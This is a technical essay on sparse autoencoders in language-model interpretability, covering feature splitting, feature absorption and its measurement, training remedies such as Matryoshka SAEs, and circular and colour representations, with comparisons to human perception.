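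### An artifact of width or a choice of level

One interpretation is that splitting is an artifact. On this view, the model represents "dog", but the sparsity objective leads an SAE with enough latents to learn separate breeds instead, and a still wider SAE would divide the breeds too. The other interpretation is that "dog" and "terrier" are both correct descriptions at different levels of detail, and the researcher picks the level by setting the SAE's width.

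People also have to choose a level of detail when they categorise things. Most people who see a picture of a terrier call it a dog, although "terrier" and "animal" are also correct. In 1976 the psychologist Eleanor Rosch and colleagues named these preferred middle categories the basic level. Participants listed few properties common to all furniture, many more for chairs, and only slightly more for kitchen chairs. They were also fastest at confirming an object's basic-level category. The preferred level can change with knowledge. James Tanaka and Marjorie Taylor reported in 1991 that experts on dogs or birds categorised animals in their own field as quickly at the narrower level as at the basic one.

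The base64 latents fit this comparison because the narrow ones distinguish cases that the model also treats differently. Leask and colleagues found further support when they tested how well single latents detected known concepts. The relationship between autoencoder width and accuracy varied across datasets, as expected if different tasks need different levels of detail.

The comparison with human categories fails where splitting removes the general concept. Someone who recognises a terrier still knows that it is a dog and can ignore the breed. In a fully split SAE, no latent represents "dog", so a researcher has to combine the breed latents to recover the concept.

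It also matters what a concept splits into. Splitting "dog" into breeds such as terriers and labradors gives finer categories within the same hierarchy. But splitting "square" into "red square" and "blue square" merges shape with colour, a dimension people can attend to separately. The wide-SAE latents that resembled several latents from narrower SAEs could be combinations of this kind.

An SAE with enough capacity should be able to contain several levels at once if splitting is only a choice of level, but if the objective keeps replacing general latents, they should not return as the SAE widens. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) tested these predictions in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* by training TopK SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector.

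Their explanation uses the example of a general concept, "pet", and two narrower ones, "dog" and "cat". If the SAE has only one latent, its direction is mostly "pet", and it is active on every pet. With two latents, the best choice is "pet plus dog" and "pet plus cat", so neither covers all pets. With three, the SAE can have "pet", "dog" and "cat", if it can activate two latents on the same input. The general latent should therefore disappear at middle widths and return at larger ones.

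The latent for words starting with "a" followed this pattern in one of the models. The table gives the share of words in three narrower groups on which it was active:

| Width | Words starting with "ab" | Words starting with "ap" | Words starting with "as" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 95% | 93% | 98% |

At the largest width, the SAE also had separate latents for the narrower groups. The drop at middle widths disappeared when Peng and colleagues let the smaller SAEs activate as many latents per input as the largest. This suggests that excessive sparsity, more than width itself, caused the split.

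General latents often survived in other cases too. About 70% of the decoder directions in the SAEs with 4,096 latents had a match in every wider SAE. The widest SAE for one model contained chains such as "Food", "Potatoes" and "Hash browns". But a latent with a matching direction can still have split. At width 2,048, the general "a" latent still pointed mainly in the "a" direction but missed most words in the three groups. When the researchers compared the latents' activity instead, 60% persisted for one model and 66% for the other.

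These results count against the claim that widening an SAE always replaces general latents with narrower ones. They do not contradict Dorrell's limit, which assumes an L1 penalty and far more latents. They also do not show whether general latents return in SAEs trained on token-by-token activations inside a language model. A direct test would be to train SAEs on those activations with several widths, sparsity levels and seeds, then check whether a general latent covers all its cases while narrower latents exist beside it, and whether the narrower latents divide the concept the same way in every run. If they do not, the split reflects the training run more than a level of description in the model.

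To match the basic level that people prefer, "dog" latents would also have to persist across widths better than both "animal" and "terrier" latents. Peng and colleagues found that latents for more common concepts were more likely to persist. If frequency were all that mattered, "animal" latents should persist best, because "animal" applies to everything that "dog" does and more.

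## Feature absorption

Feature absorption is harder to notice than the splitting of "starts with L" into one latent for capitals and another for lower-case letters. In absorption, a general latent survives alongside narrower ones but is inactive on some of the cases its label covers, and the label doesn't show which. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a small language model trained on children's stories. In an SAE with 300 latents, one latent was active on female words, including "she", "girl" and the names Lily and Sue. In an SAE with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent was inactive on "Lily", which now had its own latent.

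### Why absorption lowers the loss

Take two factors that a model stores along perpendicular directions of length 1. Let p be the direction of a parent factor, "starts with S", and q the direction of a child factor, "is the word 'short'". The parent is present on 25% of inputs. The child is present on 5%, always with the parent, and each has strength 1 whenever it is present. An SAE with two latents could represent these inputs in two ways:

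| Input | Share of inputs | Activation | Separate latents (parent, child) | Absorbing latents (parent, child) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither factor | 75% | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Parent alone | 20% | p | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Parent and child | 5% | p + q | 1, 1 | 0, 1.41 |

The separate latents have decoder directions p and q. In the absorbing version, the child latent points along p + q. That vector has length √2, so a latent with a unit-length decoder direction needs a value of about 1.41 to produce it. Both versions reconstruct every input exactly.

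The absorbing version is sparser. The average number of active latents falls from 0.25 + 0.05 = 0.30 to 0.20 + 0.05 = 0.25, and the average L1 penalty falls from 0.30 to 0.20 + 0.05 × 1.41 ≈ 0.271.

Training can move from the solution without absorption to the one with it in small steps. If the child latent takes over a fraction δ of the parent's contribution, then on inputs with both factors the parent latent has the value 1 − δ and the child latent √(1 + δ²). Their sum is 2 when δ is 0, about 1.62 when δ is 0.5 and 1.41 when δ is 1, so each step lowers the penalty. *A is for Absorption* proves the same for decoder directions of unrestricted length, where the average penalty falls linearly from 0.30 to 0.25. Shi and colleagues point out that this proof compares solutions within one family and does not establish that the best possible SAE absorbs. Dorrell's condition partly closes this gap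 by ruling out any optimum with distinct latents for a parent and a child that never occurs without the parent.

The parent latent is zero on "short" because its encoder subtracts the strength of q from the strength of p. Its decoder direction is still exactly p, so anyone who compared only decoder directions with the true factors would find a perfect match for "starts with S" and miss the problem.

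The SAE in the paper's toy experiment learned this solution when trained on data with these frequencies. Two other factors, which occurred independently, kept accurate latents of their own. The researchers then let the parent's strength vary slightly. Because the child latent adds p and q in a fixed proportion, the parent latent now made up the difference. Its value was 1 when the parent was alone and 0.22 when both factors were at full strength, and it switched off when the parent's strength fell to 0.75. The paper calls this partial absorption. It also appeared when the hierarchy was imperfect, with the child occurring without the parent 5% of the time, although the parent latent then fell only to 0.67.

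Absorption can also occur without an L1 penalty. In a similar experiment with 12 factors, a BatchTopK SAE, which has no such penalty, absorbed a parent factor. The SAE was limited to an average of two active latents per input, but an average of 2.14 factors were active, so it could not have used a separate latent for every active factor. Absorption lowers the average number of active latents to 1.90, which is within the limit. The experiment therefore does not show whether a BatchTopK SAE with a higher limit would absorb factors as readily.

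### "Starts with S" and the word "short"

To look for absorption in a real model, the researchers gave Gemma-2-2B prompts that listed a few words with their first letters and ended with a new word whose first letter the model had to supply. They also trained a probe for each letter on the activations at the new word. First letters work well for this test because the correct answer is always clear.

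One of the Gemma Scope SAEs for layer 3 has about 16,000 latents, with an average of 59 active per token. Its latent 6510 seemed to detect words starting with S, with an F1 of 0.81. It was inactive on "short", even though the probe detected the S and the model could spell the word. Latent 1085, which responds to variants such as "short" and "SHORT", was active instead.

Latent 1085's decoder direction also had a slight cosine similarity with the "starts with S" probe, 0.12, about a fifth of latent 6510's. But its value on "short" was about five times as large as the values latent 6510 typically reaches, so it added about as much of the S direction to the activation as latent 6510 typically does.

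The researchers ran two ablation tests to check whether the model used that contribution. In the first, they set each latent to zero in turn on "short" and measured the change in the model's score for the letter S relative to its average score for the other letters. Removing latent 1085 lowered this difference by more than 6, while no other latent changed it by as much as 0.5. However, the model needs information about which word it is spelling, so losing that information could also have caused the drop. In the second test, the researchers removed the probe's direction from latent 1085's decoder direction before repeating the ablation, and the latent no longer had a significant effect. The model's answer had therefore depended on the part of latent 1085 that points towards S, not on the other information the latent contributes about the word.

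These tests make a strong case for one latent and one word. They cannot establish how common absorption is.

### Measuring how often it happens

The paper's absorption rate automates the same procedure. For each letter, the researchers use a k-sparse probe to find the latent or latents that act as its detector, so that an ordinary split into capitals and lower case does not count as absorption. They then collect the tokens on which all of these latents are inactive but the full probe correctly detects the letter. On each such token, they estimate the effect of ablating every latent. A token counts as absorbed if the latent with the largest effect

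- has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe, and
- has an effect at least 1.0 larger than that of any other latent.

The absorption rate is the number of absorbed tokens divided by the number of tokens on which the probe correctly detects the letter. If the probe finds 1,000 words starting with S, the S latent misses 300 of them, and 150 of those pass both tests, the rate is 0.15. The other 150 misses remain unexplained.

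The measured rate is probably too low. It leaves out tokens on which two or more latents share the absorbing, and it misses all partial absorption because it requires the main latent to be completely inactive. The measure also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, because by then the model has copied the letter from the word to the position where it will give its answer, so ablating latents at the word changes nothing. The researchers chose the thresholds by inspecting examples, though they report that a range of values would have worked about as well. Shi and colleagues add that nobody has estimated how often the measure counts a token wrongly, so the undercount is likely but not certain.

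Every SAE the researchers tested showed absorption, including hundreds from Gemma Scope and others they trained on small Qwen and Llama models. Average rates reached about 0.35 and were higher in wider and sparser SAEs, with no clear pattern by layer. Rates also varied widely between letters. In very sparse SAEs, first-letter latents were usually correct when active but missed many words that started with their letter. In less sparse SAEs, they missed fewer of these words but were active on more wrong ones.

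The effect of width also appears in SAEBench, a public set of tests that its developers ran on more than 200 SAEs. Shi and colleagues report that increasing the width from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents improved reconstruction for all seven types of SAE but worsened absorption for six of them. A wider SAE has more latents for individual words, and each can absorb a first letter.

More training does not seem to reduce absorption. In *C2R*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained BatchTopK SAEs with 65,536 latents on Gemma-2-2B. The absorption rate averaged 0.19 after 500 million tokens and was 0.21 in a run with a billion tokens.

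### A first letter that depends on the word

People who can spell judge whether a word begins with S by its first letter alone, so they treat "short" and "sold" alike. The value of latent 6510, however, depends on which S word it receives.

In general recognition theory, feature absorption resembles a failure of perceptual separability. If a latent's value stands in for the perceived value, separability requires the "starts with S" latent to have the same distribution of values for every word that starts with S. A test in Garner's style could use "sold", "told", "sank" and "tank", which pair each of two first letters with each of two endings. A latent that tracked only the first letter would respond equally to "sold" and "sank". If a "sank" latent had absorbed the S, the "starts with S" latent would respond only to "sold".

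Absorption can also affect colour and shape, which people separate easily. If every octagon in a collection of road signs is red, the arithmetic for "starts with S" and "short" also applies to "red" and "octagon". An SAE could learn a "red" latent that is active on other red signs but not on stop signs, which people also see as red. A "stop sign" latent would represent their colour instead.

### Training SAEs that absorb less

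Matryoshka SAEs, named after Russian nesting dolls, are the best-known remedy. Bussmann and colleagues put the latents in a fixed order and choose several cut-off points m₁ < m₂ < … < mₙ, the last of which is the full width. The SAE must reconstruct each activation from the first m₁ latents alone, again from the first m₂, and so on. Training minimises the sum of the errors:

‖x − x̂(m₁)‖² + ‖x − x̂(m₂)‖² + … + ‖x − x̂(mₙ)‖²

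Here x̂(m) is the reconstruction from the first m latents. Training enforces sparsity as in other SAEs.

Suppose the smallest group contains the "starts with S" latent but not the "short" latent. If the S latent is active on "short", the small group reconstructs p and misses q, for a squared error of 1. If it is inactive, the group misses both and the error is 2. Absorption therefore adds 0.05 × 1 = 0.05 to the average loss. With an L1 weight of 0.1, it reduces the L1 penalty by only 0.1 × (0.30 − 0.271) ≈ 0.003. Hedging would still lower the small group's error, because a fifth of the S inputs in this example are "short" and its one latent would do best with a fifth of q mixed in. The full dictionary's error term penalizes that mixture.

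In a toy experiment with a tree of parent and child factors, an ordinary SAE's parent latents switched off when the child factors were present. A Matryoshka SAE's parent latents stayed on, and its decoder directions matched the true factors with only small overlaps.

Jin and colleagues propose a different remedy, which they call cross-sample consistency regularisation, or C²R. For each latent, they find the latent with the most similar decoder direction and add a penalty of

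(cosine similarity)² × (‖zᵢ‖ + ‖zⱼ‖)

where ‖zᵢ‖ is the square root of the sum of latent i's squared values over a whole batch of inputs. In a batch of 100 inputs with the frequencies above, separate latents have norms of √25 = 5 and √5 ≈ 2.24. Their directions are perpendicular, so the penalty is zero. The absorbing latents have norms of √20 ≈ 4.47 and √10 ≈ 3.16 and a cosine similarity of 0.71, which gives a penalty of about 3.8.

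The method's theoretical guarantee concerns the sum of the norms and holds only under a certain condition. With these numbers, the sum is lowest when the child latent has absorbed a third of the parent's contribution, so the cosine term has to remove the remaining absorption. Jin and colleagues found that the condition held for 88% of the absorbing pairs they checked in their trained SAEs.

They compared C²R with Matryoshka SAEs and with OrtSAE, a 2025 method that penalises similar decoder directions regardless of how active the latents are. All three were variants of BatchTopK SAEs with 65,536 latents, trained on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B with an average of 100 active latents. The first two columns of results are averages over five training runs, with 95% confidence intervals for absorption. The output score is 1 if the model's predictions stay the same when the reconstruction replaces the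 activation, and 0 if they change as much as they would if the activation were set to zero. Dead latents are those that never activate.

| SAE | Absorption rate | Output score | Dead latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.191 ± 0.024 | 0.9621 | 0.06% |
| Matryoshka | 0.036 ± 0.007 | 0.9597 | 0.10% |
| OrtSAE | 0.082 ± 0.020 | 0.9615 | 4.61% |
| C²R | 0.066 ± 0.019 | 0.9628 | 0.90% |

Matryoshka training reduced absorption the most, by about four fifths. It had the lowest output score, but the difference from plain BatchTopK was small, and at layer 20 of the same model the Matryoshka SAE scored slightly higher than BatchTopK. C²R did not measurably worsen reconstruction at the chosen strength. Doubling its strength lowered absorption further, from 0.059 to 0.043 in single runs, but also lowered the output score from 0.963 to 0.952. The intervals for C²R and OrtSAE overlap, so the experiment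 does not clearly separate them.

The ranking held in Llama-3-8B, where absorption was 0.147 for BatchTopK, 0.098 for OrtSAE, 0.041 for C²R and 0.035 for Matryoshka. In Qwen3-8B, all the rates were below 0.01, even for plain BatchTopK. The paper tested only one layer of each of these models, so absorption may vary as much between models and layers as between types of SAE.

Automated label scores averaged 0.931 for both the BatchTopK and the Matryoshka SAEs, although absorption was five times as common in the BatchTopK SAEs. A label such as "starts with S" predicts a latent's behaviour well on most text even if the latent is inactive on a few words.

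In *Tree SAE*, Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026) build the hierarchy into the SAE. They give many latents a parent, and a child latent can be active only when its parent is. Training also uses nested reconstruction errors like those of a Matryoshka SAE, and periodically moves dead child latents to other parents. On GPT-2 small, Tree SAEs with about 24,000 latents showed about as little absorption as Matryoshka SAEs and reconstructed activations better. However, many of their latents were dead, because a child whose parent is rarely active gets little training.

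The same experiments included SAEs based on matching pursuit, which choose latents one at a time to explain what the earlier ones missed. These SAEs had the best reconstruction of the four types but more absorption than ordinary TopK SAEs. Better reconstruction therefore doesn't indicate whether general latents activate on all the cases they should.

Cao and colleagues also show that a general latent can be active whenever a narrower one is without representing a broader concept that includes the narrower one. One latent in a Tree SAE responded mainly to words about time, such as "today" and "morning", but was also weakly active whenever a child latent responded to words such as "Republican" and "Democrat". To screen out such pairs, the researchers train a probe to detect the child's cases and require both latents' decoder directions to align with the probe. Many more pairs passed this test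 in Tree SAEs than in other SAEs, though some of the parent-child pairs built into Tree SAEs still failed.

All of these methods add assumptions that may not suit the data. Shi and colleagues report that in the synthetic test with 3,200 unrelated factors, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of the factors, while a Matryoshka SAE recovered 0.03%, or about one. Those data had no hierarchy for the nested groups to follow. C²R may push apart latents for distinct concepts that the model stores along similar directions. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* notes that Matryoshka latents can still be redundant and can differ between training runs. Its own method repeatedly retrains the SAE and keeps the latents that matter most to the model's predictions, which left a reusable core of only 197 latents.

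### Whether the gaps belong to the model

An SAE with feature absorption may still describe the model correctly, since the model itself may merge factors that occur together. Perhaps Gemma-2-2B stores "short" as a single unit that includes its first letter, and has a separate unit for the first letter of other S words. If so, latent 6510's inactivity on "short" would accurately reflect how the model represents the word.

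The toy experiment shows that absorption is weak evidence that a model merges the parent and child factors. The researchers built the two as separate factors, and the SAE still absorbed one into the other. If an SAE produces the same gap whether or not the model merges the factors, finding a gap does not show which is true.

Comparing SAEs trained on the same activations is a better test, because gaps that came from the model should persist when the SAE changes. At layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, replacing ordinary BatchTopK training with Matryoshka training cut the absorption rate from 0.19 to 0.04, with nearly the same output score. Most of the gaps therefore depend on how researchers train the SAE, which removes the reason to treat them as a discovery about the model. This does not prove that the model has a general unit for each letter, because Matryoshka training favours general latents by design,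 as Shi and colleagues also point out.

The second ablation test on "short" is more direct evidence against the reply. The model's answer depended on the part of latent 1085 that lies along the S direction, which the probe had learned from S words in general. Later layers therefore seem to read the first letter of "short" in the same way as that of other words. However, the test cannot show how the model stores the letter. Olah's code has one neuron for each coloured shape and no unit for red, yet removing the direction that later layers use to read redness from the "red square" neuron would still end that neuron's influence on colour judgements.

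A weaker form of the reply holds, which is that the description as a whole can be accurate even though "starts with S" is the wrong label for latent 6510. The absorbing SAE in the toy example loses no information, since it reconstructs every activation exactly and the child latent's decoder direction includes the S in "short". A researcher could recover the letter by adding up how much every active latent contributes along the S direction, but would need to know that direction beforehand, usually from a probe trained on labelled words. *A is for Absorption* suggests that researchers might instead detect absorption from the mismatch it leaves between a latent's encoder and decoder, and use it to work out which concepts are parents of which.

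An intervention that bypasses the SAE would be more decisive. Researchers could take the activation for "short" and replace its component along the S direction with a component along the T direction. If the model then gave T as the first letter but its other outputs still fit "short", the letter would be a separate variable in the model even for this word. If the change also disrupted outputs that depend on the word's meaning, the merged latent would be the better description.

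## Circles, colours and other concepts that do not reduce to single directions

A word either starts with S or it doesn't, so a model can store that fact along one direction. The days of the week fit less easily on a line, because Monday and Sunday would be at opposite ends although they are neighbours. A circle keeps neighbouring days together but needs two directions. Some language models arrange the days in a circle, and an SAE then has to rebuild the circle from latents that each add a single direction.

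### Irreducible features

Engels and colleagues define a feature as a function that maps each input in some set to a point in a space of one or more dimensions. A feature with several dimensions is reducible if some rotation and shift splits it into two parts that either are independent, like latitude and longitude, or form a mixture. In a mixture, one part is zero on some inputs, and those inputs do not overlap with the rest. Dog breed is a mixture if each breed has its own direction, because no dog has two breeds. A feature that fits neither description is irreducible.

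Real activations rarely meet either condition exactly, so the paper measures how close they come. The separability index is the mutual information between the two parts, a and b, at the rotation that makes it smallest:

S(f) = min I(a; b)

Mutual information measures how much one part reveals about the other, and it is zero when they are independent. Despite the index's name, a high value means that the feature is hard to separate. The mixture index is

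M(f) = max P(|v·f + c| < ε√E[(v·f + c)²])

where the maximum is over all directions v and offsets c, and the researchers set ε to 0.1. This is the largest share of points that fits into one narrow, straight band. If two features are equally common and never occur together, one band can hold at least half of the points, because each feature is zero whenever the other is present. For points spread evenly round a circle, the best band holds about 22%. An irreducible feature has a high separability index and a low mixture index.

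Engels and colleagues searched for multi-dimensional features by grouping the decoder directions of SAEs by cosine similarity and rebuilding activations from one group at a time. In GPT-2, groups for the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century each formed a circle. A score combining the two indices ranked them 9th, 28th and 15th among 1,000 groups, though another combination put the months 105th. The circles usually appeared in the second and third principal components (the directions in which the points vary most, in order). The first component tracked how strongly the feature was present, so the full shape was closer to a cone. The researchers found few other interpretable multi-dimensional features, and could not tell whether such features are rare or their method had missed them.

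### Moving a point round the circle

To test whether models use these circles, Engels and colleagues gave them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B correctly answered 31 of 49 questions about days and 125 of 144 about months. The researchers trained a probe to read a position on the circle from the activation at "Monday". They then changed that position to another day's and set the rest of the activation to its average. In early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt about the other day. The circle was therefore enough to control the answer, although the model may normally use other information as well.

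The plane the researchers found with the SAE worked nearly as well as the trained probe. At layer 8 of Mistral, using the plane left the original answer's score 2.01 below the new answer's, compared with 2.58 below for the probe. At layer 6, the plane still produced a gap of 2.32, while the probe from layer 8 had almost no effect.

Mistral also placed "very early" on a day closer to the previous day and "very late" closer to the next, so the positions between days had meaning too. But a model can have a circle without being able to calculate with it. GPT-2 has circles for days and months, yet it correctly answered only 8 of the 49 questions about days and 10 of the 144 about months.

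### Irreducible and integral

Irreducible features, such as circles, resemble integral dimensions in two ways. The coordinates of a point on a circle constrain each other, since fixing one leaves at most two possible values for the other. A circle also has no preferred axes, just as the Euclidean distance that fits people's ratings of integral dimensions doesn't depend on the choice of axes.

However, irreducibility depends on which values occur together, so it does not measure whether people can ignore one dimension while judging another, which is what integrality concerns. Hue and brightness are the textbook example of integral dimensions, but if an experimenter makes colour patches in every combination of the two, the definition can divide the colours into a hue circle and an independent brightness direction. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that their definitions are statistical and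 not based on interventions.

An irreducible feature can also be a single dimension for people. Psychologists count hue as one dimension, although its values form a circle and a model needs two directions to store them. The two coordinates of the hue circle are therefore not a pair of integral dimensions. We can't tell from the circle's shape whether hue is integral with brightness.

### Why a sparse autoencoder tiles a circle

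Suppose a model stores hue on a circle of radius 1 and the SAE has decoder directions spaced evenly round it, with an angle d between neighbours. A point at angle t from one direction, on the way to the next, is an exact sum of those two directions with the values

z₁ = sin(d − t)/sin d  and  z₂ = sin t/sin d

The L1 penalty depends on z₁ + z₂, which simplifies to cos(t − d/2)/cos(d/2). This is 1 when the point lies on a decoder direction and largest when it is halfway between two. Averaged over the whole circle, with d in radians, the cost is

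tan(d/2)/(d/2)

| Decoder directions | Angle between neighbours | Average L1 cost, exact reconstruction | Average squared error with one active latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 90° | 1.27 | 0.182 |
| 8 | 45° | 1.05 | 0.050 |
| 12 | 30° | 1.02 | 0.023 |

With ideal latent values, adding latents always lowers the L1 penalty, but by less and less as the penalty approaches 1. A TopK SAE has no L1 penalty, so four directions are enough if it can use two active latents for the circle. If it can use only one, closer spacing reduces the error, as the last column shows. Either way, the objective favours tiling the circle with latents that each respond to one part of it. A category such as "dog" can split by breed, but a hue circle has no natural divisions, so the range of hues that a latent covers depends on how many latents share the circle.

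Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, observed this tiling in ReLU SAEs trained on points from a circle. Each latent was active on an arc, and adding latents kept reducing the loss slightly until there were dozens. When the points' distance from the centre varied between 0.5 and 2, adding latents beyond about two per dimension, one for each end of each axis, no longer helped.

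The calculation above does not predict this, because changing the radius multiplies every L1 penalty by the same amount. The likely explanation is the encoder, where a ReLU latent is active only on one side of a straight line. A line 0.92 from the centre cuts a 45-degree arc from a circle of radius 1 and a 125-degree arc from a circle of radius 2, but misses a circle of radius 0.5. No single threshold therefore gives the latent the same range of hues at every strength. The cones in GPT-2 suggest that strength varies in real models, so tiling may be less extensive there than the ideal calculation implies.

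Extensive tiling could use up latents that rarer concepts need. Michaud and colleagues modelled the trade-off by assuming that the i-th most common feature occurs with a frequency proportional to i^−(1+α), and that giving a feature n latents reduces its loss to n^−β. The number of features an SAE finds then grows in proportion to its width N if β is larger than α, but only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)) if β is smaller. In one simulation, the most common feature was a manifold, a curved shape that the SAE could keep tiling, and all the others needed one latent each. An SAE with 100 million latents found only 3 million features.

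Michaud and colleagues could not determine which case applies to real SAEs. The frequencies of latents in Gemma Scope suggested an α of about 0.5 to 0.7, while hollow spheres in six to eight dimensions gave a β of only about 0.05. Together, these values would imply the bad case. But the SAEs trained on points of varying strength stopped accumulating latents early. In the Gemma Scope SAEs they examined, few decoder directions nearly coincided, whereas many would if a large number of latents crowded onto one small shape.

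### Capture, shattering and dilution

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, studied manifolds of many shapes. They treat an activation as a sum of points, one from each of the few manifolds present. An SAE captures a manifold if a single small group of latents rebuilds every point on it. The group may have no more latents than the manifold has dimensions to fill, which is two for a circle and three for a sphere. Tiling can take two forms, shattering and dilution:

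| Outcome | Which latents are active | Relation between the latents |
|---|---|---|
| Capture | The same small group at every point | They activate together |
| Shattering | Different latents in different places | They exclude each other |
| Dilution | Many overlapping latents, with no small group that suffices | Some activate together and others exclude each other |

The standard for capture is strict. Two latents that can't be negative can only represent points in the wedge between their decoder directions, so a circle centred on zero needs at least three latents. An SAE could miss the standard by one or two latents and still represent the circle using only a few.

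The researchers first tested these ideas on synthetic data containing eight kinds of shape, including circles, spheres, doughnut shapes and helices. They created six versions of each, giving 48 manifolds in a 128-dimensional space, and formed every input by adding points from four of them. They then trained TopK SAEs with 512 latents, of which between 3 and 25 could be active at once, and measured how well a few latents could reconstruct each manifold.

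Capture scores were highest when about four latents were active. With fewer, unrelated manifolds shared latents, and with many more, each manifold had redundant latents. The peak does not mean that capture was complete, because four active latents are too few to give each of four manifolds a group of two or three.

Bhalla and colleagues then trained five types of SAE (L1, JumpReLU, TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka) on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B. The SAEs had 32,768 or 65,536 latents, and the main analysis covered only SAEs that explained more than 85% of the variance. They collected activations from sentences that varied one thing, such as the temperature, a person's age or the day of the week. Averaged over manifolds and SAEs, the reconstruction kept improving as latents were added well beyond the number that capture allows. They classed this as dilution. The gap was too large for the strict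 standard alone to explain.

In most of the SAEs, some year latents responded to the last digit, so they were active for one year in every ten, while others carried information about the decade. The two kinds can identify a year together but not separately. For the days of the week, different latents responded most strongly in different parts of the space around the circle. TopK SAEs divided this space by angle and L1 SAEs divided it with straight boundaries, consistent with the assumptions Hindupur and colleagues had identified in each type. The boundaries between latents therefore depended partly on which type of SAE the researchers chose.

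### The geometry of colour in language models

Colour is a good test case because people find hue and brightness hard to separate, and because colour scientists have measured how alike colours look. CIELAB, a standard colour space, has one axis for lightness, one from green to red and one from blue to yellow. Distances in this space roughly match the differences people see.

In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021) compared CIELAB with three language models, BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA. They placed 18 common English colour words in sentences such as "the skirt is red" and correlated the similarities between the words' activations with the similarities between the colours in CIELAB. BERT's best layer reached a rank correlation of 0.24, where 1 would be perfect agreement. FastText, a simpler method that gives every word one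 fixed vector, reached 0.23. Text therefore contains some information about how colours look, but on this measure BERT extracted hardly more of it than FastText.

Later work found clearer shapes. In *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) found that an OpenAI text-embedding model arranges colour names in a loop that follows the colour wheel. They had removed names for pale and very bright colours, so the loop shows the order of hues but gives little information about lightness or saturation. They also found that the circles for days and months in Mistral 7B bend into a third dimension, which earlier two-dimensional plots did not show. Bending may be useful to a model because a later layer can read only smooth waves from a flat circle, rising over one half and falling over the other, while extra dimensions let it read narrower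 ranges.

Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo (2026), in *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models*, report weak agreement with CIELAB in newer models. Their score is 1 when two sets of items have the same pattern of similarities. On samples of 122 English colour descriptions, it peaked between 0.20 and 0.26 in five text-only models and fell to between 0.08 and 0.17 by the last layer. In Llama, Mistral and Qwen, the peak came before the first layer, where the activation is just the average of the vectors for the pieces of the description. Part of the agreement may therefore come from shared words, as in "light blue" and "dark blue". In the four models tested on the full English dataset, the score peaked at 0.31 to 0.40 for descriptions with a basic colour word such as "red", and at 0.07 to 0.10 for those without one.

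Even so, a linear probe on Mistral distinguished warm colours from cool ones with 97% accuracy at layer 6. A model can therefore make one division of hue easy for a linear probe to detect, even if its arrangement of colours does not closely match human perception. Neither result shows whether hue and lightness have their own directions, because rotating the activations does not change the score that Loyola and colleagues used.

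### What latents do with colour

Bhalla and colleagues gave Llama about 900 prompts containing hex codes, the six characters that specify colours on web pages. At layer 19 the activations lay roughly on a bowl-shaped surface, where hue varied around the bowl and lightness varied along a second dimension. When the researchers moved an activation along the surface, the probabilities of colour names changed smoothly, so the shape affects what the model writes. The arrangement may come partly from the codes themselves, since similar colours often have similar codes.

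Single latents did not reproduce this arrangement. They showed mixed selectivity for hue, meaning that they did not divide the hues cleanly among themselves. A latent that responds to "light blue" is weak evidence that the model treats hue and lightness as integral (as a whole), as people tend to, because SAE training can favour tiling a surface with such latents even if the model stores hue and lightness along separate directions.

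Sparse coding can also separate hue from lightness. Belsten, Frady and Olshausen (2026), in *Emergence of unique hues from sparse coding of color in natural scenes*, applied it directly to colours from 503 photographs, without a language model. They simulated the responses of the eye's three types of colour receptor and rescaled them to vary equally in every direction. Their objective was the same as that of an L1 SAE, but they calculated the best latent values for each colour instead of training an encoder. The directions they obtained depended on how many they allowed:

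| Number of directions | Where they pointed |
|---|---|
| 4 | Red, yellow-green, and a bluish black and white |
| 5 | Red, yellow-green, blue, black and white |
| 6 | Red, yellow, green, blue, black and white |
| 7 | As with six, but brown and a dark blue or purple replaced black |
| 8 | As with six, plus brown and violet |

The four hues in the six-direction solution are the ones many people describe as pure, although researchers dispute whether they are special. Rotating the hue directions away from these hues increased the loss. Red and green were never active together, nor were blue and yellow, or black and white, so the six latents worked as three dimensions with two ends each.

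With five or six directions, sparse coding gave lightness a separate axis from the hues, even though people have difficulty attending to hue and brightness separately. The axes came from the statistics of natural colours, but they may still correspond to something in human vision. This is possible because people can have preferred axes for dimensions that they cannot attend to one at a time, such as pitch and loudness.

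A network can also tie colour to properties that people easily separate from it. *On Color Alignment in VAE Latent Spaces and Its Applications* (2026) examines image autoencoders, which compress pictures and rebuild them. In these networks, colour reduces to one direction for luminance and two for opposing colours. But the channels that carry colour also carry spatial information, so a large enough colour edit also alters the picture's spatial content.

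### Groups of latents

A defender of SAEs can reply that these results count only against reading latents one at a time. Many latents together can represent a circle or a surface of colours accurately, just as many neurons together represent an animal's location. In support of this, Bhalla and colleagues found that single latents matched poorly between different SAEs, but the coordinates that all the latents together gave to points on a particular manifold matched well. Two SAEs can divide the same circle at different places, which may explain some of the disagreement between training runs that Paulo and Belrose found.

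The agreement is less impressive than it sounds because, as Bhalla and colleagues point out, any SAE that reconstructs activations accurately must preserve their arrangement. Two accurate SAEs would therefore agree about a circle even if their latents divided it arbitrarily. The groups are also useful only if someone can find them without already knowing the concept.

Their method for finding groups uses the Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets. It records each latent i as sᵢ = 1 when active and −1 when inactive, and gives each pattern of activity a probability proportional to

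exp(Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ hᵢsᵢ)

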